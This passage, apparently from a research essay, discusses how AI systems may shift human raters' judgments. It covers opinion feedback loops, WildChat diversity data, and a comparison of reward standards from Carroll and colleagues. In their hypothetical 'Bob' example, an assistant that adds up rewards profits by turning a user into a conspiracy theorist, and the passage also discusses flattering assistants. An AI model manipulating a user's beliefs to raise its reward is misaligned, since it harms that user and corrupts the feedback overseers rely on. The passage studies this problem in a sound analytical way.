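The left side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes on each trip from the AI to the people and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, this factor is 1.21, so after ten trips the old evidence counts nearly seven times as much as it did at first. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and cannot outweigh the old evidence, so the errors in the earliest measurements become permanent. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81. Only 12% of the old weight remains after ten trips, and the group converges on the truth.

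The proof's most important assumption is that people never account for the AI having learned from them. In practice, people might account for this or check the AI's answers against other sources. Qiu and colleagues also note that an AI may have sources of knowledge that do not depend on human opinion. They leave open how strongly these factors would counteract the loop.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and an authority that those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum. One was whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down. The authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people revised their views in response.

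On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, they started out divided around the middle and ended close to 0.9. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic. The simulated people were also all copies of one language model, so they may have agreed with each other more readily than 100 real people would.

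The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had on a free site offering OpenAI's models. The researchers arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, and measured how varied users' messages were. Let *T* be the number of concepts in the whole tree and *S* the number on the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts from the messages. Diversity is

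$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[T/S]}{\log T}$$

It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the tree held a million concepts and every pair shared a branch of 1,000, it would be 0.5.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Their diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the data do not show a general narrowing. The evidence of narrowing was stronger after changes of model version. The trend in diversity turned downwards after all three changes with enough data to analyse. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed towards a loss after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

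The downturns could have other explanations. A new version may attract different users or tasks, although the analysis of active users partly controlled for this. It may also answer requests properly the first time, so people send fewer follow-up messages. With only three dates, the downturns could also have coincided with news events or the school calendar. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the downturns occurred.

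The diversity measure also captures the range of topics, not opinions. If 1,000 people argue about abortion, half on each side, their messages score low on diversity. Even a real narrowing of opinion would not be enough to show a feedback loop without evidence that the new version learned it from users of the old one.

The analysis also does not test whether people's language is converging. Chatbot-written summaries resemble each other closely, and people who read many of them may start to write in the same style and to value it in others' prose. A developer who scraped their writing would then train on that style even if no chatbot had written any of it. Raters' judgments could plausibly shift this way, but uniform chatbot text is not evidence that people's own writing has become more uniform.

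### When a changed judgment is a distortion

The dot experiment had a correct answer, so it is easy to say that the accurate algorithm taught people something and the biased one misled them. A developer can likewise check raters' judgments against the facts wherever facts are available. If people who use AI become better at spotting wrong dates or faulty code, their standards have improved, and the developer should prefer their new ratings to their old ones.

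How people arrived at a new judgment is a less reliable guide to whether it is correct. Glickman and Sharot point out that someone who believes an AI is better at a task is rational to learn from it, even if she learns its bias. Questions of tone, taste or how to live may have no correct answer to check against. In those cases, the developer has to decide whether to use a person's earlier opinion or her later, conflicting one.

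*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has one fixed reward. In this paper, the reward depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI can change. Here θ covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, not a model's weights as in earlier formulas. The same action can therefore have a high reward under one state of mind and a low reward under another.

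In their example, Bob has an assistant that can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want it to, even if he later comes to believe them. But seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. The first showing scores -100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If leaving him alone scores zero, an assistant that adds up the scores finds that showing him the theories every time ties with leaving him alone after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three.

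The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him into the habit. Most people would then side with the later self, even if they think only the original Bob's opinion should count in his case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. They compare eight standards for deciding what an AI should maximise and find a weakness in each.

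| Standard | What counts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's opinion at each moment | Rewards converting Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | Her opinion at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays off after one step |
| Initial reward | Her opinion at the start | Blocks legitimate changes of mind, and may still change her in pursuit of an old goal |
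| Natural shifts | The opinions she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her develop better ones, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current opinion, provided the AI leaves its development unchanged | Forbids useful influence such as teaching or therapy, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only her immediate reaction | Permits clickbait, and makes the AI less capable of long-term help |
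| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every state of mind she could reach must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | One objection is enough to forbid useful influence, so often only inaction qualifies |

The initial-reward standard has the least obvious weakness. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and finds that he hates it. An assistant that follows only his original ambition keeps him writing poetry anyway, so it changes him and makes him miserable.

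Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to the final-reward standard, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Collecting new ratings may not help. Once Bob believes in conspiracies, he will say he wants more of them, and a retrained assistant will agree with him. Bob and the assistant then reach a stable point, as a recommender does when it causes the viewing it predicts.

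The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each standard can fail but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows what the person wants in every state of mind and what would have happened without the AI, both of which are hard to find out in practice. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends with changing preferences without first solving the problem in theory.

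A developer of a general assistant could accept changes in judgment that make raters more accurate on questions with known answers. Where raters have only come to like a style, the developer could give their new preference less weight or collect ratings from people who do not share it. The developer would still be choosing whose taste matters, but would be doing so openly.

### How a study could isolate rater shift

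A developer needs to know that AI caused a change in raters' judgments before deciding whether the change is good or bad. Each of the following study designs rules out some other explanations.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare users of AI with people who have not used it | Changes that affect everyone, such as news or fashion | The groups may have differed from the start | Partly: Cheng and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users |
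| Have the same people rate a stored answer twice | A change in the answer or in who is rating | Familiarity, memory, news and chance | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues with research ideas |
| Control which AI people are exposed to | Most differences that existed beforehand | Whether a short experiment resembles years of use | Yes, by Glickman and Sharot in short tasks |
| Randomise exposure for months and repeat the same ratings | Nearly all of these explanations | People who drop out, and AI that participants use elsewhere | Proposed in part by Qiu and colleagues, who did not run it |

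Comparing users with non-users becomes less useful as AI spreads. Adults who have never used a chatbot may soon be unusual in other ways, and they still read text that chatbots wrote. Old ratings could serve as a baseline, but only if the developer kept the rated answers and can have similar people rate them again.

A stronger test would combine random assignment with repeated ratings. One group would use a flattering assistant for several months and the other a candid one. Before and after, both would rate the same stored answers without knowing which system had written them. The difference in shift between the two groups is

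$$\Delta = \left(\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{flattering}} - \left(\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{candid}}$$

Suppose the average rating of a set of candid answers falls from 7.0 to 6.3 in the first group and from 7.0 to 6.8 in the second. Then Δ is −0.7 − (−0.2) = −0.5. Memory, boredom and events in the news should affect both groups alike, so the half-point difference comes from the assistants. Including some answers with known mistakes would show whether either group had become better or worse at noticing mistakes. A third round of ratings, some months after the assignment ended, would show whether the change lasts.

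Such a study would need about 310 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference, with one stored answer per person. This estimate is based on Zhang and colleagues' data, in which individual changes in the score of the repeated idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Using several stored answers per person would reduce the number of people needed but take more of each person's time.

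Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. AI companies are better placed to run such experiments because they already assign users to different versions in A/B tests. They would have to keep the assignment in place for months and then have both groups rate the same answers, whereas in an ordinary A/B test each group rates only the version it has been using.
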